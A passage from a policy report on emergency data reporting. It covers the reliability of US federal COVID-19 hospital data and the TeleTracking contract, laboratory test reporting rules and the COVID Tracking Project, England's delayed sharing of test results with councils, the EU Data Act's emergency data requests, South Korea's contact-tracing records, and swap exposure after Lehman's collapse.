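| To 14 July 2020 | Reported to the CDC at least once | 73 percent |
| June to mid-July 2020 | Reported to the CDC on most days | 54 percent |
| July 2020 | HHS's figure for the CDC's network | 85 percent |
| 30 July 2020 | Reported something to HHS in the past week | 92 percent |
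| November 2020 | HHS officials' figure for HHS Protect | Over 80 percent |
| June 2021 | Reported some data to HHS Protect | At least 95 percent in every state but Alaska and Colorado |

The 92 percent figure left out veterans' and rehabilitation hospitals, which the CDC had counted. HHS said these hospitals treated very few COVID-19 patients, which is a reasonable ground for excluding them, but the change makes the rise from 85 percent look larger than it was. For example, if the CDC had dropped 1,000 hospitals that never reported from its list of 6,256, its reporting rate would have risen from 73 to 87 percent with no additional reports.

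Coverage clearly rose over the following year. But HHS had changed who collected the data and also put more pressure on hospitals to report it. From 2 September 2020, hospitals had to report in order to receive payments from Medicare and from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Few hospitals can survive without that money. HHS officials told GAO that reporting increased after the change, and there is no good reason to think the CDC's network would have done worse under the same rule.

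The errors continued into the autumn. PBS's *Hospitalization data flawed in Missouri, perhaps elsewhere* reported that Missouri's count had been too low since 17 October because of trouble entering data in HHS's portal. In Kansas the number of patients in intensive care had fallen from 80 to one without explanation.

### Two federal answers for Wisconsin

The journal Science then published an investigation of HHS Protect, and Becker's Hospital Review summarised the findings. On 16 November 2020, HHS Protect showed 71 percent of Wisconsin's hospital beds as full, while another federal system, run by HHS's own emergency preparedness office, showed 91 percent.

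In a state with 10,000 hospital beds, 71 percent occupancy leaves 2,900 free and 91 percent leaves 900. If the number of patients were growing by 100 a day, the state would run out of beds in 29 days at the lower occupancy and in nine days at the higher. An official with 29 days might reasonably wait, while one with nine would need to cancel operations and find extra nurses at once.

The two systems could have counted the same number of patients but different numbers of beds. For example, 7,100 patients would fill 71 percent of 10,000 beds, or 91 percent of about 7,800. Hospitals were unsure which beds to count. Officials in one state told GAO that 80 percent of hospitals' questions about reporting concerned definitions, such as what counted as an intensive care bed. In another state, hospitals did not know whether to include beds for newborns. When HHS Protect launched in April, it had no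 data dictionary, a document that defines each item. The OCC, by contrast, had settled its definitions with the nine banks before they sent any data.

Science had also obtained an internal CDC analysis. It found that HHS Protect's figures differed from the states' own by more than 20 percent in 30 states, and that its inpatient data had been erratic in 21 states over the previous two months, according to Healthcare IT News' *CDC analysis raises questions about HHS COVID-19 patient data tracking system*. A CDC source called HHS Protect's data poor and the analysis "slipshod". HHS replied that it had made the results more reliable over the same two months.

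The CDC was not a neutral judge, because it had lost the job to HHS Protect. A gap between federal and state figures also doesn't show which is wrong. In Alabama, one official thought the state's count was up to 20 percent too low, because hospitals could lose Medicare money for not reporting to HHS but faced no similar penalty from the state. *Changing COVID-19 cases and deaths detection in Florida* found far more admissions in HHS's data than in the state's, and concluded that HHS's data were more complete. The Wisconsin case is harder to excuse, because both figures came from the same department.

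### What GAO found in 2021

GAO reviewed the system between September 2020 and August 2021. It read HHS's rules, guidance and reporting forms, and interviewed officials at HHS and the CDC. It also interviewed five hospital associations, two associations of epidemiologists, a body representing local health officials, and officials in Florida, Iowa and New Jersey. GAO chose the three states for variety, so the views of their officials may not be typical. The review is good evidence of how people experienced the system and what they used it for, but GAO did not check the bed counts against hospitals' own records.

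HHS was the main user of the data. After the remdesivir programme ended in September 2020, federal teams searched it for hospitals short of beds, staff or protective equipment. By June 2021 they had flagged about 2,600 possible shortages. States dealt with about 1,500 of them, and about 100 needed federal help such as medical teams or supplies. Officials checked the remaining 1,000 or so and found that they required no action.

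Flagging 2,600 cases to find 100 that need federal help may be reasonable in an emergency. But officials in one state said the shortages were over by the time HHS called. Officials in another said some shortages had never existed, because the form did not show that hospitals in the same group shared supplies.

Almost nobody else GAO interviewed used the data. All three states relied on their own systems, which they had set up before HHS Protect. One automatically received bed figures from its hospitals every ten minutes. It asked for the number of beds available, which its officials found more useful than the number in use. Epidemiologists wanted more detail about individual cases. Hospitals arranging to transfer patients used local information. HHS said that at least five other states relied on HHS Protect and that several hundred people elsewhere had access. HHS officials cited the number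 of password reset requests as evidence that these users were active.

Much of the reporting burden fell on hospitals. By June 2021 HHS was asking them 116 questions, some optional, with more than 52 items due every day. HHS estimated that this took a hospital an hour and a half a day, but hospitals said it took longer. Small and rural hospitals often had nobody to do it at weekends. Hospital associations and state officials told GAO that more notice and some testing of the questions would have produced better data. In January 2021 GAO had recommended that HHS set up a committee of experts to agree on common standards. HHS accepted the idea but had not set up the committee by June, citing the pandemic and a lack of resources.

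### The contract and the non-disclosure agreement

Congress had trouble finding out what HHS had bought. On 22 July 2020 Senators Charles Schumer and Patty Murray wrote to TeleTracking's chief executive, Michael Zamagias. They requested a copy of the contract and asked how the company had won it, whether other firms had competed for it, who owned the company, and whether anyone had told it not to share the data.

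TeleTracking's lawyer replied in a letter on 3 August that the contract was subject to "a broad Non-Disclosure Agreement", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *TeleTracking Claims NDA On Trump Admin Contract, Baffling Senators And Experts*. The agreement restricted the release of non-public information, including confidential, privileged and "procurement-sensitive" material. The lawyer said the company was pleased to provide other information.

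Government contracts often protect a supplier's trade secrets, but specialists had not seen a confidentiality clause used against Congress in this way. Charles Tiefer, a former acting general counsel of the House of Representatives, wrote that he had read thousands of pages of contracts and never found one that expressly directed a contractor to withhold information from Congress. Later that month American Oversight (2020), a watchdog group, filed a request with HHS for the agreement.

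HHS's account of the award also changed. Public records first listed the contract as sole-source, meaning no other company had competed for it. After the senators' inquiry, HHS blamed a "coding error" and said there had been a competition, according to WNYC's *Irregularities in COVID Reporting Contract Award Process Raises New Questions*. HHS would not name the other bidders. NPR's *HHS Renews $10.2 Million Contract For Controversial COVID-19 Data Tracking Company* reports that NPR could find no other company that had known about the contract, that officials in the health secretary's office had fast-tracked it, and that HHS still renewed it.

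None of this shows that TeleTracking did poor work or tampered with the figures. But the secrecy made it harder to answer people who suspected political interference, and HHS could have avoided much of that suspicion by publishing the contract in July.

### Later improvement and the return to the CDC

The data got much better. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer group that compiled figures from the states, had called the federal hospital data unreliable in August 2020. By December it found that HHS's counts of patients and new admissions had stabilised and largely agreed with the states', after allowing for delays and different definitions. This was more favourable than the CDC's assessment from about the same time. But the group compared numbers of patients, which could be roughly right even if the occupancy percentages were still wrong.

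On 7 December HHS published figures for individual hospitals for the first time. It had previously published state totals, and the new figures partly addressed the researchers' complaint from July. WABE, an Atlanta radio station, reported that outside researchers had helped to vet the data. The COVID Tracking Project described the release as the most detailed data yet on COVID-19's effect on American hospitals.

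Researchers came to rely on the system. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, a study of hospital forecasting, counts its admissions data among the most important and reliable signs of the virus's spread in the first three years, with over 95 percent of hospitals typically covered each day. *Quality of Federal COVID-19 Data* (2022), by HHS's planning and evaluation office (ASPE), rated the hospital data as accurate, timely and consistent, but only partly satisfactory on detail and credibility. ASPE was assessing its own department, and it inferred accuracy largely from the requirement that hospitals report.

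The CDC's network replaced TeleTracking on 15 December 2022 as the source of data from hospitals that reported directly, according to a note to HHS's *COVID-19 Reported Patient Impact and Hospital Capacity by State* records. HHS Protect's public website stopped updating on 2 February 2023 and sent visitors to the CDC, according to a notice in the data catalogue Dateno.

Hospitals, which were legally required to report, did so about as fully to the CDC after the handover as they had to TeleTracking, which suggests that full reporting didn't depend on the company. *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates* found that in the typical state over 90 percent of hospitals reported admissions in September 2020, and that the share stayed at least that high until December 2023, a year after the switch back. HHS had also never relied completely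 on TeleTracking. By April 2021 it had approved 32 states to report directly for their hospitals, and the CDC's network was still running for other purposes.

Hospitals' duty to report lapsed at the end of April 2024, and reporting to the CDC became voluntary, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Reported Patient Impact and Hospital Capacity by State Timeseries (RAW)*. Medicare reinstated a smaller requirement from 1 November 2024, under which hospitals had to report weekly, through the CDC's network, on their beds and on patients with COVID-19, influenza or RSV, another respiratory virus.

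## Requiring laboratories to report test results

American laboratories had to report COVID-19 test results to their states from the start, whereas hospitals could choose whether to report their bed counts until September 2020. The national testing data were still poor. In late April 2020, the CDC's count of tests was about a third lower than a count kept by volunteers, and the White House was using the volunteers' figures.

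### From the swab to the CDC

A test usually started at a doctor's office, hospital or drive-through site, where staff took a swab and filled in an order form. A laboratory analysed the swab and sent the result to whoever had ordered the test and to the state or local health department. The state removed the patient's name and passed the record to the CDC. In spring 2020, data went missing or arrived late at every step.

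The longest delays arose inside the laboratories. Quest Diagnostics, one of the two largest commercial chains, began testing at a single site in California and soon received more swabs than it could process. On 25 March its backlog was 160,000 tests, according to KPBS (2020), a public broadcaster in San Diego. Adding two more laboratories and a faster test raised Quest's capacity to over 30,000 tests a day. Even so, 115,000 tests were still waiting in early April, almost four days' work even if no new swabs arrived.

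In March 2020, the veterans' hospitals of Los Angeles waited a median of five days for COVID-19 test results from an outside laboratory, according to the study *Widespread severe acute respiratory coronavirus virus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) laboratory surveillance program*. When the hospitals moved testing to their own laboratories at the end of the month, the median fell to two days and then to one.

Test results took longer again when infections rose in the summer. Labcorp's *Media Statement* (2020) of 8 July says that heavy demand and scarce supplies had raised the company's average time to deliver results from 1–2 days to 4–6. Quest, its main rival, took even longer.

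| Date in 2020 | Quest's average | Labcorp's average |
|---|---|---|
| July | 7 days or more for most of the month | 4–6 days, falling to 2–3 |
| Start of August | 5 days published, 8.4 days in internal records | 2–3 days |
| Late August | 1–2 days | 1–2 days |

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, attributes the difference partly to geography, since Quest did a lot of business in Florida, Texas and California, where cases were surging. Quest also served more hospitals, whose patients were given priority. By 26 August both companies had recovered, as Quest's figures and a second Labcorp *Media Statement* (2020) show.

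The two figures for Quest at the start of August come from WRAL's *Documents show major lab's coronavirus tests took days longer than publicly stated*, a report based on company records that CNN obtained. Quest said the published five days was a forecast for swabs arriving that day, while the 8.4 days was the actual average for results it had just delivered. This is plausible because Quest's times were falling and it reported a three-day average later that week. But a health official who took the published number as a record of performance would have badly underestimated the delay. Ordinary patients, who made up 60 percent of the total, had waited about eleven and a half days on average. A result that late is little use for contact tracing, since most infected people are no longer infectious by then.

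No reporting law could have shortened these waits, because a laboratory has nothing to report until it has finished the test.

### Blank fields, faxes and missing negatives

Health departments had struggled for years with laboratory reports that lacked details the clinic had never supplied. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting*, a study of disease reports to a large county before the pandemic, compared the ways of sending them:

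| Field | Doctors' reports | Faxed laboratory reports | Electronic laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street address | 87 percent complete | 57 percent | 76 percent |
| Phone number | 78 percent | 66 percent | 76 percent |
| Race | 78 percent | 0 percent | 74 percent |

None of the 1,001 faxed reports gave the patient's race. The electronic reports went through a health information exchange, a network on which hospitals, doctors and laboratories share records. The exchange may have filled some gaps from patients' hospital files, so replacing fax machines with computers alone might not make reports as complete.

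Negative results often did not reach the state. California appeared to have 59,000 tests awaiting results, but many of its laboratories were not reporting negative results to the state. When they changed their reporting, the number fell to 15,000 overnight, according to Bloomberg's *White House Uses Data Collected By Journalists to Count Virus Tests*. Laboratories and counties also sometimes sent a large batch of old results on one day, which the COVID Tracking Project called a "dump". An official looking at a single day's figures could mistake a dump for an outbreak.

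The last set of problems arose between the states and the CDC. Some states counted people tested, while others counted samples, of which one person may give several. The CDC also counted antibody tests, which detect past infection, together with tests for current infection. GAO criticised both practices in June 2020, according to The Hill's *Watchdog report finds delays, testing inaccuracies in government response to COVID-19*. On 2 April Deborah Birx, of the White House coronavirus task force, had complained that the federal government was receiving only about half of all test results.

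### How unreported negatives distort positivity

Officials used positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, to judge how widely the virus was spreading and whether they were testing enough people. Suppose laboratories carry out 1,000 tests and 100 are positive. The true rate is 10 percent. If the laboratories report every positive but only 400 of the 900 negatives, the state calculates

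100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 20 percent

In general, if p is the true rate and r is the share of negatives that laboratories report,

apparent positivity = p ÷ (p + r(1 − p))

In the example, p is 0.1 and r is 4/9. A state that knew r could correct its figures, but it would need the missing reports, or a sample of them, to learn r.

A change in reporting does more harm than a steady gap. Suppose the true rate doubles to 20 percent over the next month, and the laboratories start reporting all their negatives. The state now records 200 positives in 1,000 tests, so the published rate is still 20 percent even though the true rate has doubled. If the true rate had stayed at 10 percent, the published rate would have fallen from 20 to 10 percent, and officials might have decided it was safe to reopen schools.

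Counting antibody tests can instead lower the positivity rate. If the state has all 1,000 results, 100 of them positive, and adds 500 antibody tests, 20 of them positive, the rate falls from 10 percent to 8 percent (120 ÷ 1,500). A state that is missing results and also counts antibody tests could publish a figure close to the true rate because the two errors offset each other.

### The federal reporting duty

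Section 18115 of the CARES Act, the economic relief law of March 2020, required "every laboratory that performs or analyzes a test" for COVID-19 to report the results. It left the details to the health secretary, whose department, HHS, set them out on 4 June in *COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Laboratory Data Reporting* (2020). Within 24 hours of learning each result, laboratories had to report it to the health department where the patient lived. CDC's *How to Report COVID-19 Laboratory Data* later specified that this included negative results.

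HHS sorted the information into three groups:

- Eighteen fields for the states and the CDC, including the test and its result, the dates of the order and the swab, and the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity, county and postcode.
- Six fields for health departments only, including the patient's name, address and phone number.
- Seven questions for the clinic to ask when ordering a test, such as whether the patient had symptoms, worked in healthcare or lived in a nursing home.

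Laboratories had until 1 August to supply all this data. According to MedTech Dive, most could have started sooner, but HHS wanted to give small, poorly funded laboratories time to adapt. Penalties for ignoring the rule ranged from warning letters to criminal charges. The commercial laboratories had reason to want a national rule. *Data Reporting for COVID-19 Testing*, by their trade association, ACLA, notes that each state had been demanding different details. However, HHS did not require a single electronic format, so agencies still had to convert some of the data.

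Section 18115 required laboratories to report to the health secretary, but HHS chose to keep the existing route through the states. It had good reason to, since local officials needed the results first to call infected people. However, the CDC still relied on each state to pass records on, which the section did not require states to do.

The rule was weakest at the order form, where most of the missing details had been left out. Laboratories had to report the patient's race, but HHS said only that those ordering a test "should make every reasonable effort" to collect it. A laboratory that received an incomplete form could ask the clinic for the missing details, but in a week with hundreds of thousands of swabs it would usually send the report without them.

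CDC figures from 2021 and 2022 suggest that this remained a problem. *COVID-19 Self-Test Data*, a CDC study, gives the share of reports with each field complete between 31 October 2021 and 11 June 2022, well over a year after the deadline:

| Field | Laboratory and on-site genetic tests | Rapid antigen tests at clinics and other sites | Home tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 97.7 percent | 98.9 percent | 83.1 percent |
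| Sex | 95.4 percent | 92.5 percent | 86.2 percent |
| Race or ethnicity | 53.2 percent | 58.4 percent | 43.0 percent |

There is no matching figure for tests before August 2020, so we can't measure how much the rule improved reporting. The nearest comparison is with the records of confirmed cases that health departments sent the CDC. *COVID-19 Case Surveillance* examined these records for April to September 2020, which includes months before and after the deadline. The CDC had individual records for 72.7 percent of known cases, and 56.9 percent of those records gave race and ethnicity. The CDC therefore knew the race and ethnicity of only about 41 percent of the people with confirmed infections (0.727 × 0.569). At the time, officials were trying to find out why Black, Hispanic and Native American people were falling ill so much more often.

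*Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts* found that records were significantly more likely to lack race and ethnicity details in weeks when cases surged, probably because overstretched staff stopped asking. In September 2020 GAO recommended that the CDC work out whether it needed the power to make states report this information. Such a power might have helped with the records that states held back, but it would not have supplied details that staff had never collected.

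Many rapid tests in doctors' offices also went unreported, although the reporting requirement covered them. Blythe Adamson, an epidemiologist who had served on the White House task force, was quoted by Good Morning America blaming the lack of a common system for collecting the results. A chain like Quest can send thousands of records a night by computer, while a small practice may have had to enter each result by hand. HHS also had far more practices than laboratory chains to police.

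According to HHS guidance reproduced by Law360, the duty to report lasted only as long as the declared public health emergency, which ended on 11 May 2023.

### The volunteers who counted the tests

The COVID Tracking Project began in March 2020 because two journalists at The Atlantic, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, could not find out how many Americans had been tested. They emailed health officials in every state and discovered that the federal government did not know either, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They joined forces with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who was compiling the same figures. More than 800 people, most of them volunteers, eventually worked on the project. They collected data from 56 states and territories every day for a year, according to the UCSF Library, which keeps the project's archive.

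The COVID Tracking Project's volunteers used public sources: official reports, news conferences and health departments' posts on Twitter. By 24 April they had counted 4.93 million tests, compared with nearly 3.2 million on the CDC's website. Three days later the White House published its national testing strategy, which credited the project as its only source for the number of tests. President Trump's earlier announcements had also been close to the project's totals. On 30 March he said the country had passed a million tests, when the volunteers had counted 973,134.

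The White House did not tell Bloomberg where its numbers came from, and it may have had other sources. But the COVID Tracking Project's *Our Analysis* lists two presidential administrations, the CDC, HHS and the Food and Drug Administration among the project's users. If the volunteers had stopped in April 2020, the main public alternative would have been a federal count that left out more than a third of the tests.

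This dependence was unusual because the government could have collected the data itself. Google and Facebook could withhold their mobility data, but the volunteers took their figures from state websites that any federal office with enough staff could have read. Building a replacement should have taken weeks, yet officials relied on the project for most of a year. The volunteers also had no contract with the government. They could have stopped at any time, and every few months they considered whether they should.

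The volunteers also could not repair the states' data. They flagged sudden jumps and explained how definitions differed, but if a laboratory had not reported its negative results to California, the project's total omitted them too.

The project published its last update on 7 March 2021. Its founders, Madrigal and Erin Kissane, had expected to work for a couple of weeks until federal agencies took over, but the government went on publishing "patchy and often ill-defined data", they wrote in a passage quoted by Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021). According to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021), they closed the project because they thought federal agencies should compile national figures and had by then seen persuasive evidence that the CDC and HHS could. Johns Hopkins University, which had been using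 the project's testing data, began collecting its own from local, state and federal sources.

### England's testing contract

England's national government had test results that local officials could not see. The country ran two main testing systems in 2020. Pillar 1 used public laboratories and mostly served hospitals. Pillar 2, which the government built from scratch that spring, tested the wider population and relied on large new laboratories and private companies. The consulting firm Deloitte helped set it up from 19 March, and test sites tracked samples with paper and spreadsheets until 13 April.

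When councils complained that they were not getting Pillar 2 results, people suspected that Deloitte's contract was the reason. *Deloitte* (Dorries, 2020), health minister Nadine Dorries's written answer to Parliament on 11 June, confirmed that the contract did not require the company to report positive cases to Public Health England, the national public health agency, or to local authorities. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Central control* (2020), some suggested that the contract prohibited Deloitte from sharing the data. Dorries's answer does not support that, since a contract that does not require reporting may still allow it.

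The missing clause probably mattered less than it seemed. Another minister, Helen Whately (2021), told Parliament in a follow-up answer that Deloitte had no role in handling results. Laboratories sent them to National Health Service systems and to Public Health England, which told local directors of public health about positive cases. Cook (2025), in *Second Witness Statement of Dominic Cook on Behalf of Deloitte LLP*, gave the UK's COVID-19 inquiry a similar account. Whately's answer was slightly oversimplified, because Cook also says that Deloitte built the platform that tracked samples and sent people their results. But he states that the health department was the data controller, which under data protection law means it decided how the data could be used. If so, the department could have arranged to give councils the results whatever Deloitte's contract required.

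Outsiders could not check the terms. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2021) is dated 29 April 2021, more than a year after the work began, and shows that the department signed the contract retrospectively.

Councils had been warning since early May that they had "no idea" where clusters of infection were, as Peters (2020) reported for the trade publication LocalGov. UK Health Security Agency's *Data in the public domain* (2020) gives the dates on which local officials got access:

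| Date in 2020 | What local officials received |
|---|---|
| 11 June | A dashboard with totals of tests and cases for each area |
| 24 June | Individual test records, weekly, with postcodes and, where available, age and ethnicity |
| 17 July | Individual records every day |
| 20 July | Names and contact-tracing details |

The totals could show that an area had a problem but not which streets to visit, so councils had usable data on 24 June at the earliest, 97 days after Deloitte started work. The delay was partly legal, because each council had to sign its own data-sharing agreement, according to BBC's *Coronavirus*. The Independent found that test sites did not routinely ask for a person's workplace or place of worship, so even then the records often lacked these details.

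Because of the delay, Leicester's council did not receive the full figures until 25 June, five days before the city became the first in England to go back into lockdown. According to The London Economic, published data showed 1,056 cases there since the start of the pandemic, while the council's new figures showed 3,216. The published data had left out two-thirds of the city's known cases. *Lessons from Leicester* points out that the city had over 100 new cases per 100,000 people a week throughout June, whereas Germany considered local lockdowns at 35 to 50. Earlier data would have given the council several more weeks to try to prevent the lockdown, though it might not have succeeded.

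### Tests taken at home

Every reporting rule described so far depends on an organisation knowing the result. When someone tests themselves at home, no laboratory is involved, and usually no doctor. HHS foresaw this problem in June 2020, before regulators had authorised any such test, but only encouraged developers to consider ways to collect the results, perhaps through a phone app.

Home tests became common in late 2021, and most people did not report their results to a health department. *COVID-19 Self-Test Data* covers results that people chose to report. In late May and early June 2022, only about 25 percent of these reports included a name, 17 percent a phone number and 10 percent an address, so a health department would have struggled to contact most of the people or to notice when someone reported twice.

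Voluntary reports can also distort positivity in the same way as California's missing negatives. Suppose 1,000 people test themselves and 100 are positive. If half of those with a positive result report it, but only a tenth of those with a negative result do, the health department receives 50 positives and 90 negatives, and positivity appears to be 36 percent instead of 10 percent.

A government could require manufacturers to build reporting into their apps, but people can read a simple test strip without opening an app. It could instead require people to report their own results, though it would have no practical way to find those who did not.

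## Using the law to demand company data in an emergency

Congress required American laboratories to report one kind of record for one disease, and did so only after the outbreak had begun. The European Union has since passed a more general law, the *Data Act* (2023). Chapter V, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets public bodies demand data that companies already hold. South Korea gave its health officials much stronger powers after an epidemic in 2015. These powers produced data within minutes but seriously harmed people's privacy. The United States gave financial regulators new powers after 2008, but these took years to produce much usable data.

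### Where the Data Act came from

In February 2020, weeks before Europe's first lockdowns, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Towards a European strategy on business-to-government data sharing for the public interest*. The group found that companies mostly shared data with governments in isolated, short-lived pilot projects. It wanted national bodies to coordinate this sharing and companies to appoint staff responsible for it. It also thought public bodies should get preferential terms and asked the Commission to explore a European legal framework.

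During the pandemic, the Commission asked phone operators for data by letter. Seventeen supplied files voluntarily, but the Commission had to take whatever each operator already produced. It proposed the Data Act in February 2022. The preamble to the final law lists weak incentives, uncertainty about legal rights, the cost of contracts and a lack of common standards among the reasons for the shortage of data sharing. Chapter V mainly addresses the incentives and the legal uncertainty, and does little about standards.

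### How a request works

National, regional and local authorities can use Chapter V, as can the Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies. They can request data from companies and other private organisations, but not from individuals or other public bodies. Police, tax and customs authorities cannot use the chapter for their enforcement work.

The public body must show an "exceptional need" for the data on one of two grounds. The first is a public emergency, which the law defines as an exceptional situation, limited in time, that threatens serious and lasting harm to living conditions, the economy or financial stability. Examples include epidemics, natural disasters and major cyberattacks. The emergency must also have been officially declared or determined under European or national law. The second ground covers tasks outside an emergency, such as producing official statistics,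 and has stricter conditions.

| | Public emergency | Other exceptional need |
|---|---|---|
| What the public body must show | It cannot get the data elsewhere in time and on equivalent conditions | It lacks specific data for a task set by law and has tried all other means, including buying the data |
| Type of data | Non-personal if that is enough, otherwise personal | Non-personal only |
| Companies covered | All sizes | All except small firms |
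| Time limit for refusing | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| Payment | None, except to small firms that claim it | Costs plus a reasonable margin |

The public body must make its request in writing. It has to specify the data, explain why it needs them and how it will use them, justify its choice of company, and name any other organisation expected to receive them. It must also set a delivery date and state the penalties for ignoring the request. Public bodies normally have to publish their requests online, which should make abuse easier to spot.

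A company can refuse a request, or ask for changes, on three grounds: it does not control the data, another public body has already obtained similar data for the same purpose and has not reported deleting it, or the request does not meet the legal conditions. An operator that receives an emergency request on a Monday must object by the following Monday or supply the data "without undue delay". If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes to the authority that enforces the Data Act in the company's home country. Chapter V sets no fixed deadline for that authority's decision.

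A public body that wants data from a company in another country must first notify that country's authority, which can pass the request on or reject it. The Commission must follow this procedure too. A request for Google's European data would therefore probably go through Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters.

The European Union also wrote detailed rules for what happens after delivery:

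- **Trade secrets:** The company must hand them over only where strictly necessary, and the public body must arrange to protect them before it receives them.
- **Use:** The public body may use the data only in ways compatible with the stated purpose. It may not use them to build a product that competes with the company's.
- **Onward sharing:** It may pass data to the public bodies named in its request, to contractors working for it, to statistics offices and to non-profit researchers. It must tell the company, which can complain to the authority if it thinks the transfer breaches the rules.
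- **Deletion:** It must erase the data once it no longer needs them and tell the company, unless the law on public records requires it to keep them. Researchers may keep their copy for up to six months longer.

These rules address several complaints from the pandemic. In one African country, a development agency was denied access to an operator's data because the original contract did not name it. Under Chapter V, that omission alone would not have excluded the agency, although the request for data would still have had to name it. European requests are also public by default, unlike TeleTracking's contract to collect American hospital data.

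### What the law would have changed in the earlier cases

If Chapter V had existed in April 2020, the Commission could have demanded the operators' data instead of requesting it. But a public body has to show that it cannot get the data in another way, including voluntarily from another company, and an operator might have objected that Google had begun publishing free mobility figures six days earlier. The Commission could have replied that Google's reports did not show journeys between areas. It would probably have won, but making the argument would have taken time.

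A request can cover only data that the company controls when the request arrives, so the Commission could not have told the operators to start recording journeys in the same way. It would still have had 17 files that were hard to compare, which was the worst problem with the operators' data.

Chapter V is also of limited use for contact tracing. When a public body needs personal data, it must request the data in pseudonymised form, with names and other direct identifiers replaced by codes. Such data can show that infected people visited a particular market, but health workers cannot use the codes to contact anyone who was there.

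The hardest case is a danger that nobody has yet recognised. In 2005 the Federal Reserve's mortgage data omitted the second loans many buyers were taking out. House prices were still rising, and there was no emergency to declare. A European authority in that position could try to use the Data Act's non-emergency ground to request anonymous totals of second mortgages. It would have to show that it needed them for a specific task set by law and had tried to buy them. Bank supervisors have separate powers, which the Act leaves in place, but other agencies could find this ground valuable. The Commission now wants to remove it from Chapter V.

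### The Digital Omnibus

On 20 November 2025, ten weeks after the Data Act began to apply, the Commission sent member states the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to European digital law. A merged version of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) shows "public emergency" replacing "exceptional need" in the title of the Data Act's Chapter V. BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated summary of the proposal, lists the deletion of the two articles that define exceptional need and the addition of a new one limited to emergencies.

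Member states had kept this change in a June draft of their negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). According to the draft, the change would reduce the burden on businesses and make requests more predictable. Public bodies could ask for data during a declared emergency, or afterwards to support the recovery. They could still request data for statistics, but only in connection with an emergency.

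Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* argues that the proposal reduces compulsory sharing to a last resort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the mechanism could become useless for public-interest work outside a crisis, and that "emergency" remains open to broad interpretation. The first warning is persuasive because governments often need data to see a crisis coming. The second is a little weaker because the law requires an official declaration, though the government that wants the data may also make the declaration.

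A smaller deletion could also slow things down by removing the original law's requirement that the Commission write a model form for requests. In comments published by the Council of the EU, the Czech government asked for this duty to be restored so that countries would handle requests in a similar way. A standard form would help a city health department a great deal if it had to use Chapter V for the first time in the first week of an epidemic.

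None of these amendments is law yet. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which the two sides can negotiate. Rudl's article and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* both lead with cookies, personal data and AI training, which suggests that emergency access to company data was not the main controversy. In December 2026 the original Chapter V still applied, including its non-emergency ground for demanding data.

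There is little experience by which to judge the Data Act's chapter on emergency requests, because no emergency on the scale of COVID-19 has tested it and no prominent request seems to have been made by late 2026. Some countries were also slow to prepare. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), Germany's parliament had passed its implementing law by late April 2026, seven months after the Data Act began to apply. National authorities matter a great deal because they examine cross-border requests and settle disputes.

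### Phone and card records in South Korea

South Korea's law developed from a failure in 2015, when Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a viral disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. Much of the spread happened in hospitals, which the government at first refused to name. In July 2015, about seven weeks after the first case, the legislature amended the country's infectious disease law to let health officials obtain information about patients and people who might be infected, including their medical, travel and card-payment records. Officials could also get phone locations through the police without a court warrant. The amendments also required the government to tell the public where patients had been.

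When COVID-19 arrived, officials already had the legal power they needed, but they still had to request the records from each organisation and wait, often for a day or more. On 26 March 2020 the government launched a computer system that linked investigators with the police, the three mobile operators and 22 card companies. An investigator could then reconstruct a patient's movements in about ten minutes. The law had been in place for nearly five years, so the time saved came from the technology and agreed procedures.

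In May 2020, after an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul, officials used the system to obtain a list of 10,905 people whose phones had been near the clubs over about two weeks. They could then contact these people and urge them to get tested. Neither Google's mobility reports nor data pseudonymised under the European rules would have made this possible. But most of the people on the list had probably never been inside an affected club, because a phone mast covers a whole neighbourhood, including nearby restaurants and flats.

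Patients lost privacy immediately because local governments published their routes, with ages, times and places, in such detail that neighbours and strangers could identify some of them. People speculated online about affairs and mocked patients for where they had gone. In March 2020 the National Human Rights Commission criticised the disclosures as excessive, and the health authorities told local governments to stop publishing details that could identify a patient. Some of the clubs in the Itaewon outbreak also served gay customers, many of whom feared that a call from a health worker would reveal their sexuality to family or employers. Seoul responded by offering anonymous tests.

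Most of the documented harm came from publishing the routes rather than collecting them. A government could have used the same records to find contacts while telling the public only which places to avoid. But collection itself may also discourage people from getting tested if they expect officials to examine their phone and card records.

South Korea recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, in a population of over 51 million, without a national lockdown. Fast contact tracing very likely helped, but the country also tested early and most people wore masks, so nobody can say precisely how much the phone and card records contributed.

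### What the market did not know about Lehman Brothers

Regulators in September 2008 also needed to find out who was connected to whom, though they were tracing debts instead of infections. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, nobody outside the industry knew who would have to pay out on credit default swaps written on its debt. These contracts work like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a named company defaults.

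Estimates of the swaps on Lehman went as high as $400 billion. An auction on 10 October valued Lehman's bonds at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed the other 91.375 cents. If the contracts had totaled $400 billion, sellers would have owed about $365 billion, enough to bring down other financial firms.

Much of the information was in a private registry run by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), a company that processes securities trades and is owned by the financial industry. DTCC had been recording credit default swaps since 2006, with firms taking part voluntarily. On 11 October, 26 days after the bankruptcy, DTCC announced that it expected only about $6 billion to change hands. The final figure, on 21 October, was $5.2 billion.

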